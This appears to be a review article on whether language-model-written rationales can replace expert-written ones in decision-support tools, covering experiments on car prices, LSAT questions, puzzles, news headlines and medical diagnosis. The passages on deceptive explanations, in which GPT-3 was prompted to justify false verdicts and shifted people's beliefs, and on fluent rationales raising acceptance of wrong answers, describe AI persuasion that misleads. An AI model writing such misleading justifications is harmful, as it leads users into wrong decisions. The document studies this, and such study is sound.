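# Whether LLM-generated rationales can replace author-curated rationales in decision support

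## What the question asks and how answers to it are measured

A decision-support system recommends an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. Researchers have tested such systems on tasks ranging from judging skin lesions to spotting fake videos. Many systems also show the user a rationale, a text presented as the reason for the answer. Much of the evidence on how rationales affect people comes from experiments in which researchers wrote, edited or picked the texts. In products, large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write their own rationales, and usually nobody checks these before the user reads them.

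*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates the basic situation. Participants see an advertisement for a used car, with photographs, technical details and an asking price, alongside a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, such as "Overpriced". Half of them also see a short rationale for the verdict. They then choose "Reasonable" or "Overpriced". Three car experts determined the correct answers beforehand, and the model is wrong on one listing in four. Participants have to judge whether the model is wrong about the listing in front of them, and the rationale may help or hinder them.

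Two questions about generated rationales are easy to confuse. A company may ask whether its product can use them instead of human-written ones, which is the question of replacement. A researcher may ask whether an effect found with carefully prepared rationales, such as a planted error misleading readers, also appears with the errors a model makes unprompted, which is the question of transfer. The answers can differ. Model-written rationales might serve users as well as an expert's on average and still contain errors of a kind no researcher thought to plant, in which case replacement would work even though the findings didn't transfer. Or the findings might transfer perfectly but show that bad rationales cause bad decisions, which would count against replacement for as long as models write more bad rationales than experts do.

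### From curated to generated

A curated rationale, as the term is used here, is one that a person wrote, edited or deliberately altered before users saw it. A generated rationale reaches users as the model produced it, with whatever errors it contains. In practice the two are ends of a range:

- An expert writes the text. Researchers often step in even here. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used expert rationales for questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. These went back to a commercial preparation guide, but an earlier research team had cut the guide's text to two sentences per right answer and had written the rationales for the wrong options itself.
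- A model writes the text and a person edits it, for length or to remove mistakes.
- A model or a researcher writes the text so that it contains a chosen flaw. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, worked with prepared flaws of this sort and left conversations over several turns to future work.
- A model writes the text and nobody edits it, but researchers choose which cases to show. Mishra and colleagues picked their 64 listings so that GPT-5.1 was right on exactly three for every one it got wrong.
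- Users see unedited text on whatever cases come up.
- The model writes the text live in a conversation, where the user can object or ask for a source and then gets a new rationale.

The definitions draw the line between the third and fourth steps. Selection is hard to classify because each text is genuine, but the sample differs from what a user of the product would see.

People can also help a model before it writes a rationale, and this help doesn't show in the wording. Cohen and colleagues showed participants Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unedited rationales for visual puzzles, but for some puzzles where the model had trouble counting the shapes, they put the counts into the prompt. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes a model trained on records of human decisions to write rationales that lead people to better decisions. Participants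 had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a passage. Those who saw only the passage were right 50.2% of the time, and those who also saw the trained model's rationales were right 63.8% of the time. These rationales were unedited too, but they are not typical of what an ordinary chatbot would write.

Researchers can observe less as studies move closer to live use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that records of these conversations capture a user's next message but mostly leave out what the user believed and later decided.

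### When the answer and the rationale come apart

Answer correctness measures whether the recommendation is right, and rationale correctness separately measures whether the facts and steps in the rationale are right. Suppose an eight-year-old car with 60,000 km and one previous owner is listed for €14,000, when similar cars sell for about €11,000. The right recommendation is "Overpriced".

| | Rationale correct | Rationale incorrect |
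|---|---|---|
| **Answer correct** | "Overpriced. Similar cars with this mileage sell for about €11,000." | "Overpriced. The car has already covered 160,000 km." |
| **Answer incorrect** | "Reasonable. The mileage is low for the car's age and it has had only one owner." | "Reasonable. Similar cars with this mileage sell for about €15,000." |

The mixed cells cause the most trouble. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the top right one "right for the wrong reason". A user who spots the false mileage may reject a correct verdict, and a user who avoids that mistake still has to work out the price from scratch. The paper calls the bottom left cell "plausible but wrong". Every statement in it is true but the decisive fact is missing, so a user who checks each claim against the advertisement will find nothing wrong.

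An experiment that pairs sound rationales with right answers and flawed rationales with wrong answers tests only two of the four possible combinations. If users then do badly on the wrong answers, nobody can tell whether the answer or the rationale misled them.

### Measuring what users do

Two rates describe how people handle a system's answers. The agreement rate is the share of correct AI answers that users accept. The recovery rate is the share of incorrect AI answers that users reject and replace with the right one. Where each case has one right answer, these are the only two ways of ending up with it, so

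user accuracy = AI accuracy × agreement + (1 − AI accuracy) × recovery.

Figures from Cohen and colleagues illustrate this. Their participants solved visual puzzles with eight possible answers, and the researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People who saw a rationale beside the answer had an agreement rate of 84.2% and a recovery rate of 16.2%, which gives 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2 = 57.0% accuracy. Another group saw a different model's answers with a probability for each option. They agreed less (75.8%) and recovered more (37.5%), which gives 60.5% accuracy. The two groups therefore differed by 3.5 points in accuracy but by 21 points in recovery. With 20 people in each group, the differences in recovery across the study's conditions just missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the example is more useful for showing the arithmetic than as evidence about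 rationales.

Overreliance means accepting AI answers that are wrong. With two options, as in the car experiment, a user who rejects the AI's wrong answer is left with the right one, which counts as a recovery. With eight options, a user can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so low overreliance does not guarantee high recovery.

Discrimination is how well users tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. It differs from the acceptance rate, which is how often they accept the AI's answers, correct or not. Suppose an AI is right on four of six yes-or-no cases, and a user accepts four of its answers and rejects two. The acceptance rate is the same whichever four the user accepts, but the user gets all six cases right if those four are the correct ones and only two right if they include both wrong ones.

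Discrimination also differs from recovery, which takes skill at the task itself. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who can always tell whether an AI is right. The AI is right 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI's help, Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake 55%, though both discriminate perfectly.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measure discrimination with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one response. The measure is

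d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of correct answers that users follow, F is the share of incorrect answers that they follow, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that users follow right and wrong advice equally often. A second number, the response bias, captures how ready they are to accept advice of any quality. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar line in terms of payoffs, separating what people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom from what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

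Berger and colleagues applied their model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct, and kept their own correct judgement in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong. They were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and they took less advice than they should have. Four of the datasets included conditions with AI explanations, which did not shift either tendency in a consistent direction. Many of these explanations were highlighted words or heatmaps, so the result is only weak evidence about written rationales.

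None of these rates proves that the AI influenced anyone. A user who would have said "Overpriced" anyway still adds to the agreement rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when a user's first answer already matches the advice. Many experiments therefore ask users for an answer before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. The alternative is to compare users who see a rationale with users who see only the answer.

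Grading decisions by their outcomes is also open to objection. Fok and Weld argue that someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly in deferring to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Using rates over many cases only partly answers this objection, because a low recovery rate may reflect a reasonable policy of deferring to a very accurate system.

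### Why trust ratings cannot stand in

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, which is much easier than measuring how they rely on it. But trust is an attitude rather than a behavior, and Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that ratings of trust or confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one mainly because it agrees with them.

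Trust in an AI and reliance on it are linked, but only loosely. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more tended to follow it more often (r = .425), but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

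Confidence ratings can also mislead researchers about whether an explanation helped, because they can rise when accuracy does not. In another of the puzzle studies by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written rationale or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

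Even if the ratings correlated perfectly with how often people follow the AI, they would not be enough to calculate accuracy, because the formula depends on which of the AI's answers people follow.

### Verification or persuasion

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld argue that a rationale contributes to this only so far as it lets the user verify the AI's answer.

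Their main example is a maze. The AI reports that a route to the exit exists and draws it. The user can check the route by following the line, which is easier than finding one, since that may require searching the whole maze. The user can then accept the answers that check out and spend effort on the rest, so the two together can outperform the AI alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a drawn route to one exit is not enough to check the answer, because the user would need the shortest routes to all three.

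Text rationales differ in whether they let a user check an answer. A passage from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is favourable, since the critic may go on to call the film terrible. On the view that a rationale should help the user check the answer, faithfulness, meaning whether the rationale reflects what actually led the model to its answer, matters less for a single decision. A justification made up afterwards is good enough if the user can check it.

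To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 published comparisons. The explanation made verification possible in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. None of the other 24 showed a gain that clearly came from the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which tasks allowed verification, and they knew the results of each experiment.

A rationale may instead merely persuade people. A fluent reason makes an answer feel better supported, so people accept more answers, both good and bad. In that case, agreement should rise while recovery stays the same or falls, whereas both should rise if rationales help people verify answers.

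The car experiment looks more like persuasion. When GPT-5.1 was right, participants followed it 69.9% of the time without rationales and 74.6% with them. When it was wrong, they overruled it 40.0% of the time without rationales and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula gives a gain in accuracy of just under three points (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3), all of it from extra agreement. Calculated from the same percentages, d′ is about 0.27 without rationales and 0.35 with them. Mishra and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effect of rationales on right advice and on wrong advice. But on average only four of a participant's sixteen listings carried a wrong verdict, so a modest improvement in discrimination could have gone undetected.

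The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a larger experiment with a similar result. Explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Overreliance was lower when sources were cited or when incorrect explanations contained inconsistencies, both of which a reader can check.

Persuasion can help when the AI is more accurate than its users, because people who simply follow it more often will be right more often. This is how accuracy rose in the car experiment. With a weaker model, the same readiness to agree can cause more errors than it prevents.

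Whether generated rationales can replace curated ones depends on how rationales work. If they work by verification, a generated rationale can replace an expert's only if it gives the user something to check, and a visible error in it may even usefully warn the user. If they work by persuasion, almost any fluent text will do. Users would then accept generated rationales as much as curated ones, but equal acceptance would not show that users could catch the model's mistakes.

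## Experiments with rationales prepared by researchers

To test whether people notice a bad rationale, researchers usually prepare one. They keep the answer the same, attach a sound rationale to it for some decisions and a flawed one for others, and compare what people decide. Because they assign the versions at random, a difference in decisions can be attributed to the rationale. Most of the evidence that errors in rationales matter comes from these experiments, but each covers only some of the four combinations of right and wrong answers and rationales.

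### A wrong reason for a right answer

Sun and colleagues asked 68 people recruited online to check facts with a language model. Participants typed in a yes-or-no question that the researchers supplied, read the model's answer and rationale, and accepted or rejected the answer. The rationale was correct or flawed, and it ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. Each participant saw all six combinations once, for a total of 408 decisions. The rationale appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant clicked a button. Each participant saw only one of these three formats, with 22 or 23 people per format.

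One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model answered that it is not, because it is in Florida. In the correct rationale, Miami is on the Atlantic and the West Coast means the states bordering the Pacific, so Miami is not on the West Coast. The flawed rationale reaches the same correct conclusion but contradicts itself by placing Miami first in California and then on the Atlantic.

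Participants accepted the answer 94% of the time with a correct rationale and 86% of the time with a flawed one. The closing sentence affected acceptance at least as much, with rates of 96% when it was confident, 91% when it was absent and 84% when it was doubtful. Trust in the information also fell when the rationale was flawed, from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The format made no significant difference.

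The meaning of the eight-point drop depends on whether the answers were right. Sun and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but they took the answers from a fact-checking dataset and planted flaws only in the rationales, so the answers appear to have been correct throughout. If so, every rejection was a mistake, and the flawed rationales lowered participants' accuracy by eight points. Many participants wrote that they had checked the model's steps to decide how far to trust it, a sensible response to a text that contradicts itself. But an experiment without wrong answers measures only agreement, so it cannot show whether such checking would help people reject a wrong answer. Confident wording also looks harmless here because it could only push people towards right answers.

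A model generated the initial rationales, and the researchers then prepared a correct and a flawed version for each question, matched in length and structure, so both versions count as curated. The researchers state in their discussion that incorrect rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale did. The experiment cannot support that comparison because every group had access to a rationale, including the people who had to click to see it. Whether an incorrect rationale is worse than none therefore remains open.

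The questions may also have been too easy to show how much people depend on a rationale. Sun and colleagues avoided specialised topics and did not ask participants for their own answer before showing them the model's. Someone who knows where Miami is will accept the right answer regardless of the rationale, which may be why acceptance stayed at 86% despite such a glaring error in the rationale.

Their seven-page conference paper lists what remains untested: conversations in which users can question the model and ask for sources, tasks with several acceptable answers, subtler signs of confidence such as length and fluency, and layouts that start with a summary and expand on request. It reports the effects of correctness and wording separately, so it doesn't show whether confident wording makes readers overlook a flaw.

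### Contradictions beside wrong answers

A contradiction did harm in that experiment because the answer was right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions that accompanied wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. This was the larger experiment mentioned earlier, in which rationales increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. In it, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two options, helped by a fictional language model named Theta. Theta's eight answers to each participant covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without a rationale, and with or without links to three sources.

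The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. This produced post-hoc rationales, which justify an answer that is already fixed. The researchers edited them for readability but not substance, so these texts are closer to generated rationales than those of Sun and colleagues are. The links came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, and led to real and mostly accurate pages.

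| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

With two options, the first column of percentages is the agreement rate and the second is the recovery rate. Adding a rationale to a bare answer raised agreement by 11 points and lowered recovery by almost 5, as one would expect if rationales persuade people. Adding sources raised both, as one would expect if sources help people verify answers. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants wrote down a follow-up question if it gave only its answer, compared with 28% if it also gave a rationale.

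The recovery rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was usually the more plausible one. The benefit of sources is also hard to interpret, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for those who had links but opened none. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway.

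Three of the twelve rationales for wrong answers contained contradictions that nobody had planted. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its figures were about 213 million people out of 430 million, or roughly half. Participants recovered from the wrong answer 30.3% of the time when the rationale contradicted itself and 16.7% when it did not. Without any rationale, the rate was about 27%, averaged over cases with and without sources. A coherent rationale for a wrong answer therefore did more harm than no rationale, and a contradiction roughly cancelled that harm. This evidence is thin because it rests on three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

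Readers in both experiments seem to have become suspicious of a text that contradicted itself. Their suspicion led some of them to reject right answers in the first experiment and wrong answers in the second. Whether visible errors help users on balance therefore depends on how often they accompany wrong answers rather than right ones, which audits of model-written rationales would have to measure.

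### What people learn from a wrong reason

A person who accepts a right answer for a wrong reason has still decided correctly, but the wrong reason may lead to mistakes later, when the person has to decide alone.

Earlier experiments had looked only at decisions made with the AI's help. Morrison and colleagues (2024) had people identify birds with AI support that gave either correct explanations or deliberately wrong or misleading ones. The wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among people who knew little about birds, as summarized by Baer, Zhang and colleagues in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) paired accurate advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles and also found that the explanations swayed people. They call this an "XAI halo effect" (XAI is explainable AI).

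Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, added a test without the AI. Their 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian architecture. They classified six buildings alone, then twelve more under one of four conditions, with 40 people in each: no AI, the AI's answer only, the answer with a correct rationale, or the answer with an incorrect rationale. The AI's answer was always right. Finally, everyone classified six new buildings alone and described each style in their own words.

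GPT-4o wrote the rationales, each up to three sentences long, and the researchers adjusted the prompts and checked the results. An incorrect rationale might justify "Art Nouveau" with features that belong to another style. The researchers made sure the features it mentioned were visible in the photograph, so participants would not notice the mistake just by looking at the building. They could find it by opening a description of the three styles, which was one click away.

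People who saw incorrect rationales did worse while the AI was helping them. The AI's answers were always right, so these people must have overruled some of them. They also did worse on the buildings they classified alone afterwards, and their descriptions of the styles were poorer. The whole session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how long this harm to learning lasts. Neither the agreement rate nor the recovery rate can capture the harm, because both describe decisions made while the AI's answer is on the screen. For someone who uses an AI system partly to learn a task, a comparison of generated with curated rationales would miss it unless the comparison included a test without help.

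### Degrees of error

All of these experiments compare a sound rationale with a flawed one, but a generated rationale may contain nine true statements and one false one. Baer and colleagues varied how correct an explanation was, though they used shading on a chart instead of text. Their 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would put each line chart in class A or class B. The AI's choice depended on a short stretch of the line, where a peak meant A and a trough meant B. The shading was supposed to mark this stretch. In one group it did so exactly, and in the others it was shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell in the right place. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted 20 without feedback.

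People were right 69.0% of the time when the shading was fully correct, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time as its correctness fell. Most of this drop had already occurred at 70% correctness, where people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The averages hide a split between participants. With fully correct shading, 23 of 51 people scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Lower correctness reduced the number of people who worked out the AI's rule, and those who failed often didn't realise it. In the group with 55% correctness, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct shading.

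Baer and colleagues also ran non-inferiority tests to check whether one option was worse than another by less than a margin fixed in advance. Their margin was ten percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 charts. Comparing 70% with 55% correctness, they could rule out a loss that large. Comparing 100% with 85%, they could neither establish a loss nor rule out one of ten points. The estimated loss there was 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. If a generated rationale is only slightly less accurate than an expert's, a comparison with about 50 people per group could easily be just as inconclusive.

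The threshold may not carry over to text. Shading that is 15% out of place still covers most of the right stretch, but if one sentence in ten of a rationale is false, it may be the sentence the decision depends on. The simulated AI was also always right, so shading that was accurate about the AI was accurate about the task too. A real model can reason badly, so a rationale can describe its reasoning faithfully and still be wrong about the task.

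### When the answer is wrong as well

An experiment can separate the harm done by a wrong rationale from the harm done by a wrong answer only if one group sees the answer alone. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) included such a group. Its 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict and then revised their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw a reason for it.

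GPT-3, an early language model, generated the reasons. To obtain a deceptive one, the researchers gave the model a true headline and had it complete the sentence "This is false because…", or did the reverse with a false headline. They generated five honest and five deceptive reasons per headline and used a program to pick the most relevant and least repetitive. They then checked the facts and logic themselves and discarded items until the set was roughly balanced. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive reason.

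A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone accounts for about 70% of the total effect in both cases, so an experiment without a verdict-only group would have overestimated the effect of the reasons by a factor of more than three. Reasons that did not logically support their conclusion were less convincing, which again suggests that readers react to some visible flaws.

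Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive reasons changed beliefs more than honest ones. An honest reason often confirms what the reader already thinks, which leaves little to change, so this result need not mean that falsehoods are more persuasive.

Errors planted in medical advice had a large effect even on doctors trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to assess their output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians had access to error-free recommendations, and the other half had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group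 each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, including the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis.

The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If performance on those did not suffer, the loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points. The errors affected the recommendations as a whole, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a wrong diagnosis from that of the reasoning behind it. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether advice with errors in half the cases is worse than no advice.

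A second trial used planted errors to test a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had 72 trained physicians diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the other models were rating errors that people had inserted, and they may be worse at spotting errors they would make themselves.

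### What researchers gain and lose by planting errors

In ordinary use, flawed rationales probably appear more often on hard questions and next to wrong answers. Users who saw a flawed rationale would then do worse even if they ignored it, so comparing these rationales with naturally sound ones would not isolate the effect of the flaw. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the flaw at random.

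Planting errors also makes rare ones common enough to study. If one generated rationale in fifty had a serious flaw, an experiment with 2,464 decisions, like that of Kim and colleagues, would include about 49 flawed rationales, each perhaps flawed in a different way. With planted errors, Sun and colleagues got about 204 cases from 68 people. Without planting, some combinations of flaw and answer might not appear at all. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, none of the twelve rationales for right answers contradicted itself, so testing the effect of a contradiction there would require planting one. Prepared rationales are therefore better than unedited output for testing whether a certain kind of flaw can change decisions.

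How much harm a model's own rationales do depends on which errors the model makes. Planted errors can be much easier or much harder to spot than the model's. Almost any reader in the United States could catch the claim that Miami is in California, whereas Spitzer and colleagues wrote their errors so that looking at the photograph would not reveal them. How easy an error is to spot probably affects the kind of harm as well as the amount. A reader who notices an error may reject a right answer, while one who misses it may accept the answer and learn something false. Neither experiment shows which of these is more common with a real model.

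The contradictions that Kim and colleagues found may be partly due to their method. They told ChatGPT which answer to defend, so it could defend the wrong answer about Brazil while giving population figures that refuted it. A model that reached the wrong answer on its own might also have got the figures wrong, leaving no contradiction for readers to notice. Kim and colleagues believed their texts were similar in nature to ordinary replies, but they did not test whether contradictions were equally common in both.

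Researchers also choose how often each combination appears, and this can change which design performs best. With Theta right half the time, sources alone gave the highest accuracy, at 52.6%. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and participants had behaved the same way, a rationale with sources would have given the highest accuracy (74.2%), followed by a rationale alone (72.1%) and sources alone (69.2%). People might behave differently with a more accurate system, though, since those who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

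## Experiments that compare human-written with model-written rationales

Experiments with planted errors show how a flawed rationale can affect a decision, but not whether people decide better with a model's rationale or an expert's. To test that, researchers have to give the two kinds of rationale to comparable groups and compare their decisions. Few have done so, partly because models have only recently become able to write rationales worth testing.

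In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to explain moves in the arcade game Frogger, using more than 2,000 explanations that 60 people gave while playing. Then 128 people watched five moves and rated three rationales for each: the network's, the human explanation that three researchers agreed was best, and a randomly chosen human explanation, which usually came from a different situation. The network's rationales scored above the random ones and below the best ones. The participants did not rate a typical human explanation of the same move, and they had no decision to make.

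Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured decisions. In one task, about 100 people per group answered 20 LSAT questions with recommendations from an AI that was right on 65% of them. The researchers found no program that could write reasonable rationales for these questions, so they used expert-written ones. People who saw these rationales were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. A rationale for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In two easier tasks, judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, the researchers could compare key phrases highlighted by a program with those highlighted by a person. Participants preferred the person's highlighting, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

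### GPT-5 against expert-written texts

By 2026 a chatbot could write the missing rationales, and Cohen and colleagues compared GPT-5's with the expert-written ones from the earlier experiment. The 80 participants were students with STEM backgrounds, who earned 10 shekels per correct answer. Each answered ten four-option LSAT questions and saw GPT-5's answer to each one. One group of 20 saw only this answer. Each of the other groups also saw either GPT-5's probability for each option, an expert-written rationale, or GPT-5's own unedited rationale. The researchers chose questions so that GPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four.

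| Shown with GPT-5's answer | Agreement | Recovery | User accuracy | User accuracy if GPT-5 were right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 60.8% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Expert-written rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 87.1% |

The first three columns are the study's results, and the formula for user accuracy links them: 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 gives 72.5% for GPT-5's rationales, and 0.6 × 68.3 + 0.4 × 36.2 gives 55.5% for the expert-written ones. Of the 17-point gap, about 12.5 points come from higher agreement and 4.5 from higher recovery. GPT-5's rationales raised both rates, as we would expect if they helped people verify the answers. Students who saw them were the only group to beat GPT-5's own 60%. Nobody in the study worked without AI, so it cannot show whether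 the students who saw GPT-5's rationales did better than they would have alone.

The last column applies the same two rates to an AI that is right 95% of the time. The gap between GPT-5's rationales and the expert-written ones grows to 20 points, but recovery now accounts for only about half a point of it. At that accuracy, a rationale that merely persuaded people to agree would do almost as well as one that helped them spot errors. The students would also score below the AI's 95%, which they could match by accepting every answer. With 89.2% agreement, even perfect recovery would bring them only to 89.7%. These figures hold only if people would treat a more accurate AI in the same way, which they might not.

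### How the expert texts came about

How to interpret the 17-point advantage over experts depends heavily on what the experts wrote. Only the rationales for correct answers came from the LSAT preparation guide mentioned earlier, in shortened form. For every other option, Bansal and colleagues wrote "a logical supporting argument" in the same style.

When GPT-5 recommended a wrong answer, then, the "expert" rationale was a researcher's attempt to argue for that answer. The prompt for GPT-5 instead asked for one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing the option and how it related to the question. A neutral description of a wrong option can reveal that it doesn't fit the argument, whereas a text written to support the option is meant to make it look right. If students saw GPT-5's comments on all four options, they also had some help in choosing a different one. The difference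 in recovery may therefore come from the instructions rather than from whether a researcher or GPT-5 wrote the rationales.

The comparison is fairer for the six questions that GPT-5 got right, because the expert text for those questions was based on a real explanation of the right answer. Students accepted 107 of 120 right answers with GPT-5's rationales and 82 of 120 with the expert-written ones. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, since both kinds of text had one or two sentences per option. But the guide's author had not written for that length, and condensing an explanation may remove a step that the reader needs. The expert texts had also done no better than a simple confidence score in the original experiment. GPT-5's rationales therefore outperformed a weak baseline, and an expert who followed the same prompt might have done much better.

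### How firm the result is

The difference in accuracy is large for groups of 20 and statistically significant (p < .001). The evidence on recovery is much weaker. With four wrong answers per student, each group's recovery rate is based on 80 decisions. Students recovered 38 times with GPT-5's rationales and 29 times with the expert-written ones. Even if all these decisions were independent, the margin of error on the 11-point difference would be about 15 points either way.

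The paper reports a significant difference in recovery across the four groups, but the figures may contain an error. The test statistic for recovery, H(3) = 22.30, and its effect size are identical to those for accuracy. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since a student's recovery rate could take only five values and the accuracy score eleven. The paper's puzzle study also compared four groups of 20 people who each saw four wrong answers, and recovery varied by about as much between the groups (16.2% to 37.5%, against 27.5% to 47.5% here), yet its statistic was only 7.59, just short of significance. The 22.30 therefore probably belongs to accuracy, and the true figure for recovery may not be significant.

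Cohen and colleagues looked for hard questions, checked GPT-5's answers and then settled on a set with four errors. This gave students a reason to use the AI and a chance to correct it, but the recovery rates also depend on how easy those four errors were to spot. GPT-5 often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities, so students got little warning from seeing them. The group that saw probabilities might have done better if GPT-5 had been less confident in its wrong answers.

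### Why the same approach failed on puzzles

Model-written rationales brought no such gain in the two studies of visual puzzles by Cohen and colleagues. In the larger study, 100 students were right 24.6% of the time when working alone and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with AI support. Adding a rationale, a heatmap or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. In the smaller study, students saw the answer first and the explanation afterwards, and the explanation did not help them tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy stayed at 33.7% where the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% where it was right. These figures combine written rationales with heatmaps. The studies show that a model's rationale can fail to add anything to its answer, but neither included human-written rationales, and an expert's might have failed too.

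The paper suggests that the form of the task may explain the contrast. Someone reading about a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes and positions, while an LSAT question and its rationale are both text. The paper also mentions that the models differed in ability and their rationales in quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the rationales for the puzzles, solved only 10 of the 16 in the smaller study. Because all of these factors changed between the studies, the paper does not conclude which one mattered.

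The prompts also differed. For the puzzles, Claude had to explain, in three or four lines, the option it thought best. Its rationales supported one answer, whereas GPT-5's commented on all four. Recovery was lowest among the puzzle groups with Claude's rationales and highest among the LSAT groups with GPT-5's. A pilot study by Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern. Highlighting the evidence for the two likeliest answers made people less inclined to follow the AI's mistakes than highlighting the evidence for one. In their main experiment, though, explaining two answers did not make people significantly more accurate overall, because they gained less from the AI when it was right.

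### When the writer has to persuade

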